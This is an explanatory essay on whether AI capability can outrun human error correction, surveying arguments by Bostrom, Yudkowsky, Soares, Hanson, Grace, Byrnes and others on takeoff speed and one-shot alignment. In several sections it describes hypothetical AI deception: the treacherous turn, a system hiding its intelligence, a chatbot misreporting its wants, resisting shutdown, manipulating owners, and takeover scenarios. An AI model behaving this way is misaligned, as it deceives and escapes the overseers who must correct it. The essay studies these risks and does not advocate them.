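# Whether AI capability growth can outrun human error correction and end in an unnoticed catastrophe

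## The argument and the steps it leaves out

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about how likely this is and how it would happen. One common argument for concern is that AI systems are growing more capable faster than people can find and fix their flaws, so sooner or later an error that nobody noticed, or that nobody could undo, will prove catastrophic.

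The last two sentences are the whole of the bare argument, and the second does not follow from the fact that systems are becoming more capable. Several further claims lie between "more capable" and "catastrophe", and any of them could be false. Written out, the chain has five steps:

1. AI systems become more capable.
2. Some of them contain serious faults.
3. People fail to notice the faults, or fail to repair them, in time.
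4. The faulty systems gain enough power or authority to do great harm.
5. Nobody can undo the harm.

### What each step adds

*Capability* is what an AI system can do, as distinct from what its operators permit it to do and what it is inclined to do. One common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A rising time horizon supports only step 1. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that greater capability does not directly imply greater danger, since a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence outside the setting in which people use it. A more capable system may even help people find faults, in which case progress at step 1 works against step 3.

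Step 2 introduces the fault, which in this literature is most often *misalignment*, in which a system pursues aims or follows tendencies that its developers and users did not intend. A system can be misaligned without being hostile or conscious. Misalignment comes in degrees, so step 2 depends heavily on what counts as "serious". Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that being unable to align AI perfectly does not by itself imply doom. The outcome depends on whether people can get close enough, and nobody knows how close that is.

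Step 3 concerns *error correction*, which means noticing a fault, understanding it, repairing it and checking the repair in time to prevent lasting harm. Much of this work is done through *oversight*, in which people, or tools they direct, check what an AI system does and can stop or change it. *Detection lag* is the time between a failure and when someone able to act on it notices. A developer who believes the safeguards are sufficient may write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

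The comparison of speeds enters at step 3 and establishes less than it seems to. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can bring about and what developers, governments and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. That gap can widen while the safeguards still have margin, and it may already be unsafe even if it has stopped widening. Neither side of the gap has an agreed scale, so step 3 follows only if "faster than people can fix" means something like "fast enough to use up the margin".

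Step 4 concerns how much a system can affect. A grave fault can do little damage if the system isn't connected to anything important, and even a narrow ability can have large effects if it works through a powerful interface. A system might gain power by taking control against its operators' wishes, or because people gradually hand decisions over to it as it performs well. Grace doubts that intelligence alone would be enough. Power among humans also depends on money, allies, legal standing and trust, and people may decline to give AI systems any of these.

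Step 5 separates a disaster from an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki define three permanent outcomes: extinction; irreversible civilizational collapse, in which survivors can never regain the capacity for a viable future; and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost meaningful influence over civilization's course and every realistic means of regaining it. A catastrophe that killed billions would meet none of these definitions if the survivors could rebuild and still governed themselves.

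A short formula shows how much the step affects the estimate. Let *p* be the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity, given such a catastrophe, avoids all three permanent outcomes. The probability of an existential outcome by that route is *p*(1 − *Q*). With invented figures of 10 percent for *p* and 90 percent for *Q*, this is 1 percent. Gradual disempowerment without any acute disaster requires adding a separate term.

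This step uses three more terms. The *critical threshold* is the point beyond which nobody can undo a failure. The *first critical try* is the first use of a system that could cause irreversible catastrophe if it were misaligned. A *warning sign* is a smaller, survivable failure that reveals a fault before the critical threshold.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) divides the argument into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise combines steps 2 to 5. Each "survival story" is a way for one of the premises to be false. In two of the four stories it examines, AI never becomes extremely powerful, in one because scientific barriers prevent it, and in the other because humanity bans the research.

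*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument into smaller steps, in a list of premises presented alongside an earlier argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Two of the review's premises are that some systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods and that some will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. Another is that some systems will develop goals that match the intended ones perfectly in training but diverge after deployment. Such a fault would not show in the system's behaviour during training, so this version's description of the fault already implies that the error goes unnoticed.

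Wherever one makes the cuts, Sienicki and Sienicki set the same burden of proof: "Each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument."

### Unnoticed, misread, unrepaired

A fault can survive because nobody sees it, because people see it and draw the wrong conclusion, or because people understand it and leave it alone. Each can happen with a building's plumbing. In one building, a joint leaks slowly inside a wall, and the beams rot before any stain appears. This is an *unnoticed failure*, a fault that those responsible do not detect before it has done its harm. In a second building, the pressure gauge drops early enough for the caretaker to act, but he decides the gauge is broken and replaces it. In a third, a surveyor reports corroded pipes. The owner believes the report but puts off the work until next year's budget, and the pipes burst in January.

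Better sensors would have saved only the first building. The caretaker needed to understand the system better, and the owner across the street needed money or somebody with the authority to insist. When a repair fails and nobody checks it, the fault goes unnoticed, like the leak in the wall, because people believe it has been fixed.

The popular form of the argument, in which nobody sees the catastrophe coming, is about undetected faults. Step 3 also holds if people misread a warning or knowingly leave a fault in place, and evidence about one of these failures is weak evidence about the others. For example, finding every fault within minutes doesn't show whether a developer would withdraw a profitable product.

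### A jump, fast growth and a threshold

Writers on AI risk use words such as "sudden" to mean a break in a trend, steep growth along a trend, or an abrupt change in the stakes. One made-up series of capability scores is enough to show how these differ.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| The same series with a jump in year 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |

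Steady doubling is fast enough that the gain in year 6 alone, 32 points, exceeds all the earlier gains combined. Yet anyone who extended the trend would have predicted every figure. Steady doubling can also be *gradual progress*, meaning improvement, fast or slow, through many intermediate systems, each modestly better than the last. A developer that released a new system every two months could sustain the doubling by making each one only about 12 percent better than the last.

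The second row contains a *discontinuity*, a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board. Going from 8 to 256 takes five doublings, so this jump equals five years of progress at the earlier rate. Because of the jump, nobody ever builds, tests or lives with a system that scores 16 or 32.

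An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. It need not involve a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. AI Impacts adds that if the growth rate rose far enough and quickly enough, people living through it would experience something much like a jump. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* similarly argues that AI might go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of economic tasks to being able to automate all of them in less than a year, without any break in the trend. How soon such AI changes the world depends on bottlenecks and on people's decisions about deployment.

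Now suppose that people can undo every failure of a system that scores below 50, but none of a system that scores above it. Steady doubling crosses this critical threshold between years 5 and 6. The growth rate stays the same, but failures can no longer be undone. A series that started at 1 and added one point a year would also cross the threshold, in its fiftieth year.

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain threshold effects using the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Adding a little more uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one, where the reaction dies out, to just above one, where it runs away. They think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but their case doesn't depend on it, because they believe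 AI systems that keep improving until they surpass humans would be fatal however fast the improvement happens.

AI Impacts uses boats as an example of a threshold in payoffs, since boats improve steadily until one can reach the next island. It also gives a reason to expect few such thresholds in anything that people value directly. If crossing a threshold promises unusually large gains, people will spend more and more to cross it, until the cost cancels much of the gain. That reasoning applies to things people pay for. It bears less directly on the critical threshold because nobody is paying to make failures irreversible.

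Because people take time to detect faults, the growth rate affects whether they find a fault before systems cross the threshold. Suppose that people always need a year to discover a fault. If a fault appears in year 1, in a system scoring 2, they discover it when the best systems score 4, which leaves plenty of time for repair. If a fault appears in year 5, they discover it in year 6, when systems score 64 and have already passed the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point with a bacterial colony that doubles every hour, stays invisible for a day or two, and then covers the dish within hours.

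### Which conclusions need a jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski (2019) asked how far the case for concern had depended on a discontinuity in AI capability. He started with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and reduced its argument to three features: the danger comes from the alignment problem (the problem of making an AI system's aims match human intentions), capability jumps sharply, and an existential catastrophe is the likely result.

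Adamczewski argues that three of the conclusions that lead to that result depend on the jump. The first is that a single AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take control. This would require it to be much more powerful than every other existing AI system. The second is that people cannot solve the alignment problem by trial and error, which is plausible if there are no intermediate systems to test solutions on. The third is the "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned system hides its aims while it is weak and acts on them once it is strong. Without a jump, people would presumably have seen weaker systems make clumsy attempts at deception first.

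By 2019 several writers had stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI capability. Adamczewski names Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argued that misaligned systems could mean human values no longer determine the future, even if progress is gradual. Others worried about dangers unrelated to alignment, such as misuse of AI or a higher risk of war between great powers. Adamczewski observes that proponents had generally worked out these newer arguments in less detail than the old one.

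Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarized the analysis and noticed that the relevant comparison had changed. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the best AI system's lead over the second best, while the gradual versions depend on the difference between AI systems and humans. Shah then asked why, in the gradual versions, people would not fix the misalignment early, while the systems are still weak, though he was not satisfied that early repair would settle the matter. His question concerns step 3 during a period when step 4 does not yet hold. An answer has to explain how a fault outlasts many generations of weak systems, whether it stays hidden like the leak, misleads people like the pressure gauge or is recorded in a report like the corroded pipes.

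### Grace's way of testing for gaps

Grace offers a general method for handling missing steps like this one. She first states what she takes to be the basic case, which is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and that such systems, at the scale likely to occur, would be able to take control of the future. She then looks for gaps in it, by which she means places where the argument needs something more and she does not know what goes there. She allows that someone may be able to fill these gaps, or may already have done so.

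After nearly every gap she adds a short sketch headed "What it might look like if this gap matters". One gap is about speed. Technology already helps people improve technology, so a feedback loop is not necessarily fast. If this gap matters, AI systems will reach roughly human level at various tasks and contribute to AI research much as earlier technologies contributed to their successors, and no superintelligent system will appear within minutes. Another gap is about how much new thinking AI adds to the world. In that sketch, AI supplies a minuscule share of cognitive labour at first and most of it only after several decades, by which time people have long experience with its attempts to gain power.

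The sketches turn an abstract doubt into a description that people can compare with events. They also show that a gap in the argument may delay an outcome without preventing it. In one sketch, AI systems fail to gain power quickly because they lack rights, positions and money, but Grace adds that they might still take power in the long run if nothing else changed.

She also reruns the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from human goals, and they can do things far beyond any individual, yet few people regard them as an existential threat. Anyone who thinks the comparison is unfair has to name the feature that makes AI different and add it to the argument.

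Grace's version of the basic case has no separate step for error correction, but her question also applies to the five-step chain. If step 2 is wrong, systems will depart from their developers' intentions only in ways that people can live with. If step 3 is wrong, people will find serious faults while the systems are weak, and the repairs will still work in later, stronger systems. If step 4 is wrong, systems will be highly capable, but their owners will keep control of the accounts, the permissions and the off switch. If step 5 is wrong, there will be large failures, some of them perhaps terrible, but societies will recover from them.

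## Arguments that rely on a sudden jump in capability

A sudden jump in capability would fill some but not all of the gaps in the five-step chain. The oldest arguments for AI risk assumed a jump, and a minority of researchers still expect one. Some of them think AI systems will cause the jump by improving themselves, and others think it will come from the discovery of a much better kind of algorithm.

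### Machines that design better machines

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

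Good's argument concerns step 1. He gives a reason to expect capability to grow quickly once machines pass a certain level, but he doesn't say how quickly. His remark about docility leaves step 2 open.

In 2008, on a blog they shared, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated how quickly AI would change the world. Hanson expected the change to take decades or longer, as it had with industry. Yudkowsky expected researchers to build human-like AI, which would then become superintelligent, or far better than humans in nearly every field, through extra computing power and its own work. He thought this last step could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a history of the dispute on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

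In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times faster than human ones. Human engineers took about 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip, and these minds could do 18 months of thinking in about 47 seconds. Alexander notes that other inputs would then limit the pace of progress, presumably including the time needed to build a chip factory.

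The example is a good reason not to assume that old growth rates will continue after the researchers themselves have changed, but a weaker reason to expect a jump. Christiano replied that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. If so, people would first live through a period of moderately fast progress, and its length would depend on how strong the feedback is.

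### Good behaviour from a weak system

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave a reason why people would miss the fault at step 3. An obvious test of an AI system is to confine it, watch it and release it only if it behaves well, but good behaviour in this test is weak evidence of good aims. Bostrom pointed out that a system with unwanted aims would also behave well if it understood that people could still switch it off. It would change its behaviour only once nobody could stop it, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

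An AI that conceals its ability can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. Yudkowsky's side of the later debate illustrated this with a hypothetical system that has an IQ of 200, doubles its IQ every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. The system has to wait a year. If it pretends to be less intelligent during that year, people will see slow progress followed by a catastrophe, even though its real ability grew smoothly.

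Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in their 2025 book, according to Astral Codex Ten's review. Developers train a chatbot named Mink to keep people chatting, and it ends up preferring some strange substitute for human conversation. During training, it tells the developers that it wants good chats with humans, possibly without realising that this is false. It pursues the substitute only after it becomes superintelligent.

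In both stories the system is already good at deception by the time it has something to hide. How likely that is depends on which systems came before it. Three systems might have the same unwanted aim. The first doesn't know that anyone is watching and pursues the aim openly. The second knows that it should hide the aim but does it badly, perhaps by giving different answers when it thinks nobody is keeping a record. The third hides it well. If progress is gradual, developers build all three and learn from the first two what to look for in the third. If there is a jump, they go straight from a system too simple to have the aim to the third, without ever having seen the fault before.

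The jump thus removes the minor failures that people normally learn from. But people might not learn the right lesson even if those failures occurred. The caretaker who replaced the pressure gauge, for example, had a warning and drew the wrong lesson from it.

### A fault that appears with the jump

In 2022 Soares described how a jump in capability, which he called the "sharp left turn", could create a fault as well as hide one. He argued that a system's abilities may at some point start working in many new areas at once, while whatever made it behave well in the old areas fails to carry over.

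Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes. The intelligence they developed also works for physics and spaceflight, but it didn't come with a matching concern for passing on genes, and people now use contraception. He argues that this happened because failed predictions correct mistaken beliefs in any area, while nothing similar corrects mistaken aims.

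Better testing would in principle help against Bostrom's problem, because there is a hidden aim to find. It would help much less against Soares's, because the fault may not exist until the jump, or may make no difference in any situation a weak system can reach. Soares's claim is more worrying and needs more evidence. Evolution is one case, and an unusual one, since nobody was checking our ancestors' aims or trying to correct them.

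### A new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that superintelligence will come from an undiscovered learning algorithm that works more like the human brain than today's chatbots do. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of capability in one place.) Most researchers who expect superintelligence think it will instead grow out of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind those chatbots, which learn mostly by predicting human text. Byrnes cites the brain as evidence that a brain-like algorithm exists. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and the same design was enough for humans to invent farming, science and rockets.

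Byrnes guesses that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario based on LLMs, the same progress takes millions of person-years. He thinks the transition would take at most two years and might happen within a single training run. Training might need only one gaming graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups could do it. He doubts that anyone would release a product before reaching superintelligence, because an engineer could spend the time needed to prepare a release on making the system much better instead.

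Bostrom described the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Good's feedback loop speeds up improvement by increasing the effort. Byrnes expects the difficulty to become very small, which would cause a jump even without self-improvement.

Byrnes expects a sudden jump mainly because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which LLMs lack and nobody has yet discovered. He also points out that LLMs had a head start, because imitating human text made them useful long before they could match people at everything. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks that once such a system reached human level, getting it past that level would take little more work.

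A critic disputes this in a reply beneath the post. The critic argues that LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but that it took many years of research to get from there to current systems. Developers would probably build a weak version of the new algorithm first and combine it with LLMs. They would also run it on a huge cluster of computers more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes about 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and adds that Go and chess programs took years to pass through the human range.

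The disagreement is over whether anything would slow research down after a system becomes impressive and before it becomes superintelligent. Byrnes says that anyone who expects smooth progress must name such a bottleneck, and he can't think of one. The critic suggests efficiency, because the first version that matches top human experts might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while.

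Byrnes doesn't argue for his starting point, that LLMs will never reach superintelligence. He says that he believes it and that people will find out fairly soon whether he is right. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits, although he names a few, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

Even if Byrnes is right about LLMs, a new algorithm need not bring a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in 2026, argues that companies will not bet on a new algorithm while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stop improving, companies will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will most likely continue from the same level at about the same rate. But the post also notes that companies already have the computing power that earlier breakthroughs had to wait for. That could help Byrnes's case, since an efficient new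 algorithm would have far more computing power available than it needed.

### Missing pieces

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), don't commit to a particular cause of a sudden jump. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger. The growth was gradual, yet only humans have been to the moon. They infer that our ancestors crossed some threshold, though nobody knows what it was. It may have been language, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that only worked together once each was good enough.

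AI systems might be missing a piece that would make them abruptly more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and say there could be a dozen other candidates. A company that supplied the last missing piece might see its system suddenly pull ahead of the others. Because nobody knows what the pieces are, nobody can tell from a current model how close it is to such a jump.

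This uncertainty makes it hard to rule out a jump, but it isn't evidence that one is near. The positive evidence for a jump is the comparison with chimpanzees, which Christiano doubts applies to AI. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes might have made them far better at both. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful, so they would already have made any small change that made a product ten times better.

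In an exchange quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. Selection for making handaxes and outwitting other humans happened to produce an ability general enough to build a reactor. He accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but he doesn't think anyone knows how different. MIRI's own supplement mentions another difference, that AI systems started out with some knowledge of language and science. If language and science carried humans across the threshold, LLMs have had some knowledge of both from the start.

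### What the owners would have to miss

Hanson thinks the kind of jump these arguments rely on is very unlikely. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that one small team and its AI would have to become better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world combined, including all other AI teams, within hours to months. Very smart machines and fast growth would not be enough, because without such a lead, law, competition, social norms and politics could still keep the AI in check, as they mostly do with firms and governments.

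Excerpts from his essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) give a list of further conditions:

- The AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
- The method works on a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through many orders of magnitude of improvement.
- The AI stops being a tool that others control and becomes an agent, which acts to achieve goals of its own.
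- Its goals change radically as it grows.
- Its owners, who test and monitor this very profitable system heavily, don't notice.

Hanson puts the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1 percent. The estimate is low largely because the scenario requires five conditions. If five independent conditions each had a 40 percent chance, all five would hold about 1 percent of the time. But some of the conditions may be correlated. One commenter on the essay suggests that an AI able to improve itself would also advance quickly. If one of the five conditions guaranteed another, the result would be about 2.6 percent, and more overlap would raise it further.

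The fifth condition matters most for error correction. Hanson complains, in the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (a reply to a 2023 restatement of his views), that his opponents explain the owners' failure to notice the AI's growth by saying that the AI is superintelligent, even though it becomes superintelligent only after that growth.

One commenter answers that the failure can be explained without a superintelligence, because developers don't know what a model can do during training or even for some time afterwards. Hanson says that companies track their revenue in detail and would quickly look into a loss of customers. The commenter replies that a misaligned system wouldn't drive customers away before it was ready to take over. The dispute then returns to Bostrom's argument, because the system would already have to be able to hide its aims.

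Another comment gives two examples of dangerous flaws that the owners of ordinary software missed for years. Heartbleed, in an encryption library that much of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for about two years. Log4Shell, in a widely used logging tool, lasted about seven years and fourteen versions. But these flaws stayed the same, while Hanson is asking about a system that changes radically as it grows, which ought to be easier to spot.

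This objection is weaker against Byrnes's version. His system is an obscure research project until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so there are no customers or revenue to watch, and the researchers may still be working out what they have. These owners could more plausibly miss something, but his version assumes an algorithm that no one has discovered yet.

Hanson also estimates, from the pace of three earlier transitions (the first humans, farming and industry), that the next one will last roughly a decade, which is long enough for ordinary testing to find problems with an AI's aims. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, another response to the restatement, drew the objection that three cases are too few to predict a fourth with any precision. That seems right, but three cases also can't show that the next transition will be much shorter.

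Hanson sees all of this as a reason to wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said he expects to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, and that people will know more about the problem by then.

### A world otherwise unchanged

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related criticism in a 2020 interview with the podcast *80,000 Hours*. He thought the classic arguments relied on a "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world has only limited AI, much like the AI of the time, until a single system with roughly human abilities appears and soon surpasses everyone.

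Garfinkel found it more natural to expect many systems whose abilities grow unevenly, with some far better than people at certain tasks and still poor at others. By the time one of them could outwit humanity in general, people would have used its predecessors for years and seen some of them go wrong. The most advanced system would also compete with others nearly as good. If so, the argument from a sudden jump fails at step 3, because people have had practice, and at step 4, because no system has a large enough lead.

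Garfinkel was careful not to overstate what this showed. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth to become much faster, but they disagreed about how sudden, extreme and local the change would be. Garfinkel also still had some sympathy for a simpler worry that doesn't need a jump, that people may build systems more powerful than themselves without being able to rule out small but important differences between the systems' aims and their own.

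Byrnes defends the "brain in a box" scenario. He grants that the world will have more chips and much better LLMs by the time superintelligence arrives, but he doesn't think they will make much difference. His argument relies on "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet, such as poorly secured computers. He argues that even if mediocre AI systems spread everywhere for five years and used up every opportunity they could find, a superintelligent system would still find many that they had missed. He says that putting three or five stages between today's world and superintelligence doesn't help, because at least one of them will still bring an enormous gain. He accepts that enough small stages would change this, but thinks the number required is implausibly large.

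Yudkowsky has given a different reason why people might not see AI change the world before a dangerous system arrives. Such a system needs no approval to do harm, but regulation could keep self-driving cars and other useful precursors off the market for years after they work, so most people would never encounter them.

Yudkowsky also doubts that rival systems would protect anyone. *Why not wait on AI risk* discusses another Hanson post and quotes Yudkowsky's claim that 20 superintelligences with different aims would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out. Hanson finds it implausible that AI systems would all merge to defeat competition. If Yudkowsky is right about this, a single system's lead matters much less, and so does the sudden jump that was supposed to create it.

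### What a jump would not settle

Even if a jump happens and developers have no intermediate systems to learn from, a catastrophe would still require something to be seriously wrong with the new system. Bostrom explains how a bad aim could stay hidden but doesn't show that the system would have one. Soares gives a reason to expect one, though it relies heavily on the comparison with evolution. Byrnes addresses the question in a second post, where he argues that brain-like AI will be misaligned unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough first.

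The fault must also lead to harm on a very large scale. Writers on AI risk often argue here that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, and that many different goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Garfinkel accepts both claims but thinks they fall far short of establishing a high risk, because they don't show which goals developers' systems will actually have. Hanson doesn't think it's obvious that capable systems turn into agents. But harm might not require an agent. A reply to him in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* describes a system that only writes plans, some of which are dangerous in ways that the people carrying them out don't understand.

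Finally, the system needs the means to cause a catastrophe. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one participant doubts that software could threaten everyone without factories and people to run them. Another answers that it could earn money by secretly selling its services, or manipulate its owners into giving it resources. A system that killed everyone would also need to keep power stations and chip factories running to survive. Byrnes thinks it could do this after very little preparation, partly because he expects there to be enough chips already to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. Even after a sudden jump in intelligence, whether he is right would depend on the hardware and robots available.

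A system that gained the means to cause a catastrophe through a sudden jump in capability would still need a motive. Byrnes describes a system that could take over the world but instead secures every data centre against dangerous AI and then deletes itself. The same jump could produce either this system or one that kills everybody.

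## Whether gradual progress lets people learn before the decisive test

If AI progress is gradual, people may learn enough from failures in weak systems to make the later, more dangerous ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradual progress doesn't solve the problem, because developers have to align a system while it is still too weak to take over, and the alignment has to hold once that system or one of its successors is strong enough to do so. If the alignment fails then, nobody will be left to study what went wrong.

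### Before and after

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* calls these two periods Before and After. Before is when an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After is when it could do both. However quickly developers get from Before to After, at some point they will switch on a system that could take over, having tested only systems that couldn't.

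Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. To find out whether he would abuse his power, you first make him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but you learn little from this because the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and deny him the real job. He also can't order the army to intimidate parliament, as a real dictator could.

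A better test would persuade an AI that it had a real chance to take over. Developers would then need to know whether the fake chance produced the same thoughts as a real one would. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this requires a theory of how the AI's mind works. Nobody could fully test that theory until an AI had a real chance to take over. The theory would also have to cover how such minds change as they become more capable, or as they design successors unlike themselves.

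A method that works Before can fail After in two ways. It may stop working, as it would if Bob had behaved well only because people were watching. Or it may keep working as well as it did but no longer be good enough. Suppose a weak system's aims differ slightly from what people want. It does mostly useful work because it can't do much else. A far stronger system with the same slight difference might find that it could satisfy its aims better without people around. Tests on the weak system would have measured its aims correctly but not revealed this danger.

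One critic of the argument replied that a change of setting doesn't by itself make failure likely. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares's side would answer that a machine gains nothing from being in Australia, while a misaligned AI gains a great deal from being able to take over. That answer is reasonable, but like Bostrom's argument about hidden aims, it assumes the system has an aim that taking over would serve.

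### One try, and what comes before it

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Most of his examples come from engineering and war. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s, knew they could never repair it in person, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections and the engineers could not fix the mistake.

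NASA launched another probe, Mars Observer, in 1992. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics thoroughly. They lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that tests on Earth could not have reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity.

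He uses France's defeat in 1940 to argue that a gradual process can still be too fast to learn from. France had learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a network of forts along much of its border, but Germany went through the Ardennes forest instead. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, and France had no time to study the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

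These cases show that people may get only one try at an undertaking even when they have plenty of experience, but they are much weaker evidence about the odds of success. A commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. Some probes did reach Mars, though they couldn't come back for repairs either. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore also depends on his claim, in the same essay, that AI companies understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

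Paul Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that experiments and failures before that try can teach people nothing about alignment, and he has accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. If Christiano is right, a long series of weak, faulty systems is very valuable, even though the final test still allows no second attempt.

Yudkowsky's defenders say he never held the view Christiano rejects. A comment under *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that Yudkowsky's position is closer to "you can't learn enough". On this reading, both sides expect people to learn something from weak AI systems but disagree about whether it will be enough for a strong one. Stories about space probes can't settle that, because the answer depends on how much weak and strong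 AI systems have in common.

### Collier and Harms

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, gives people more than one shot. She found it very hard to believe that, without some radical discontinuity, doom is certain or every attempt to prevent it must fail. An earlier version of the review went further, saying that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion and that Yudkowsky and Soares considered work on today's AI irrelevant to superintelligence.

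Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that he thought Yudkowsky would call present work insufficient, not irrelevant. Harms compared the situation to a killer asteroid detected late. Engineers would have learned a great deal from earlier space missions that would help them deflect it, but they would still have only one chance. Failure would be final because it would kill everyone, whether or not the asteroid resembled anything they had dealt with before.

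The comparison with an asteroid isn't exact. Engineers who worked quickly enough could launch a second mission after the first one missed, but a superintelligence would stop people from trying again after a failed attempt. Working faster wouldn't help, although working on weaker systems first might.

Harms agreed that a long period with AI that isn't yet very dangerous would help. He compared it to a role-playing game in which players practise on weak enemies before facing a powerful one. But he regarded this as practice on easier problems, not as extra attempts at the hard one. People could learn from a weak system's failed takeover attempt, but they would still have no experience with a system strong enough to succeed. He was unsure how similar the first dangerous system would be to its predecessors. It might be the first to put much effort into plotting, since plotting is of little use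 to a system that can't win.

Replying under Harms's post, Clara Collier withdrew her most extreme wording about the intelligence explosion, but she still thought the book's story required a radical break between the first dangerous system and those before it. She also objected that Harms had assumed a misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, when that would depend on the world as well as on the system. The takeover in the book, for example, relies on advanced biological engineering, and biologists she had spoken to doubted that anyone could do such engineering without many slow experiments. She expected a wide range of systems that are better than human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and what happened with those systems would depend a lot on how people responded.

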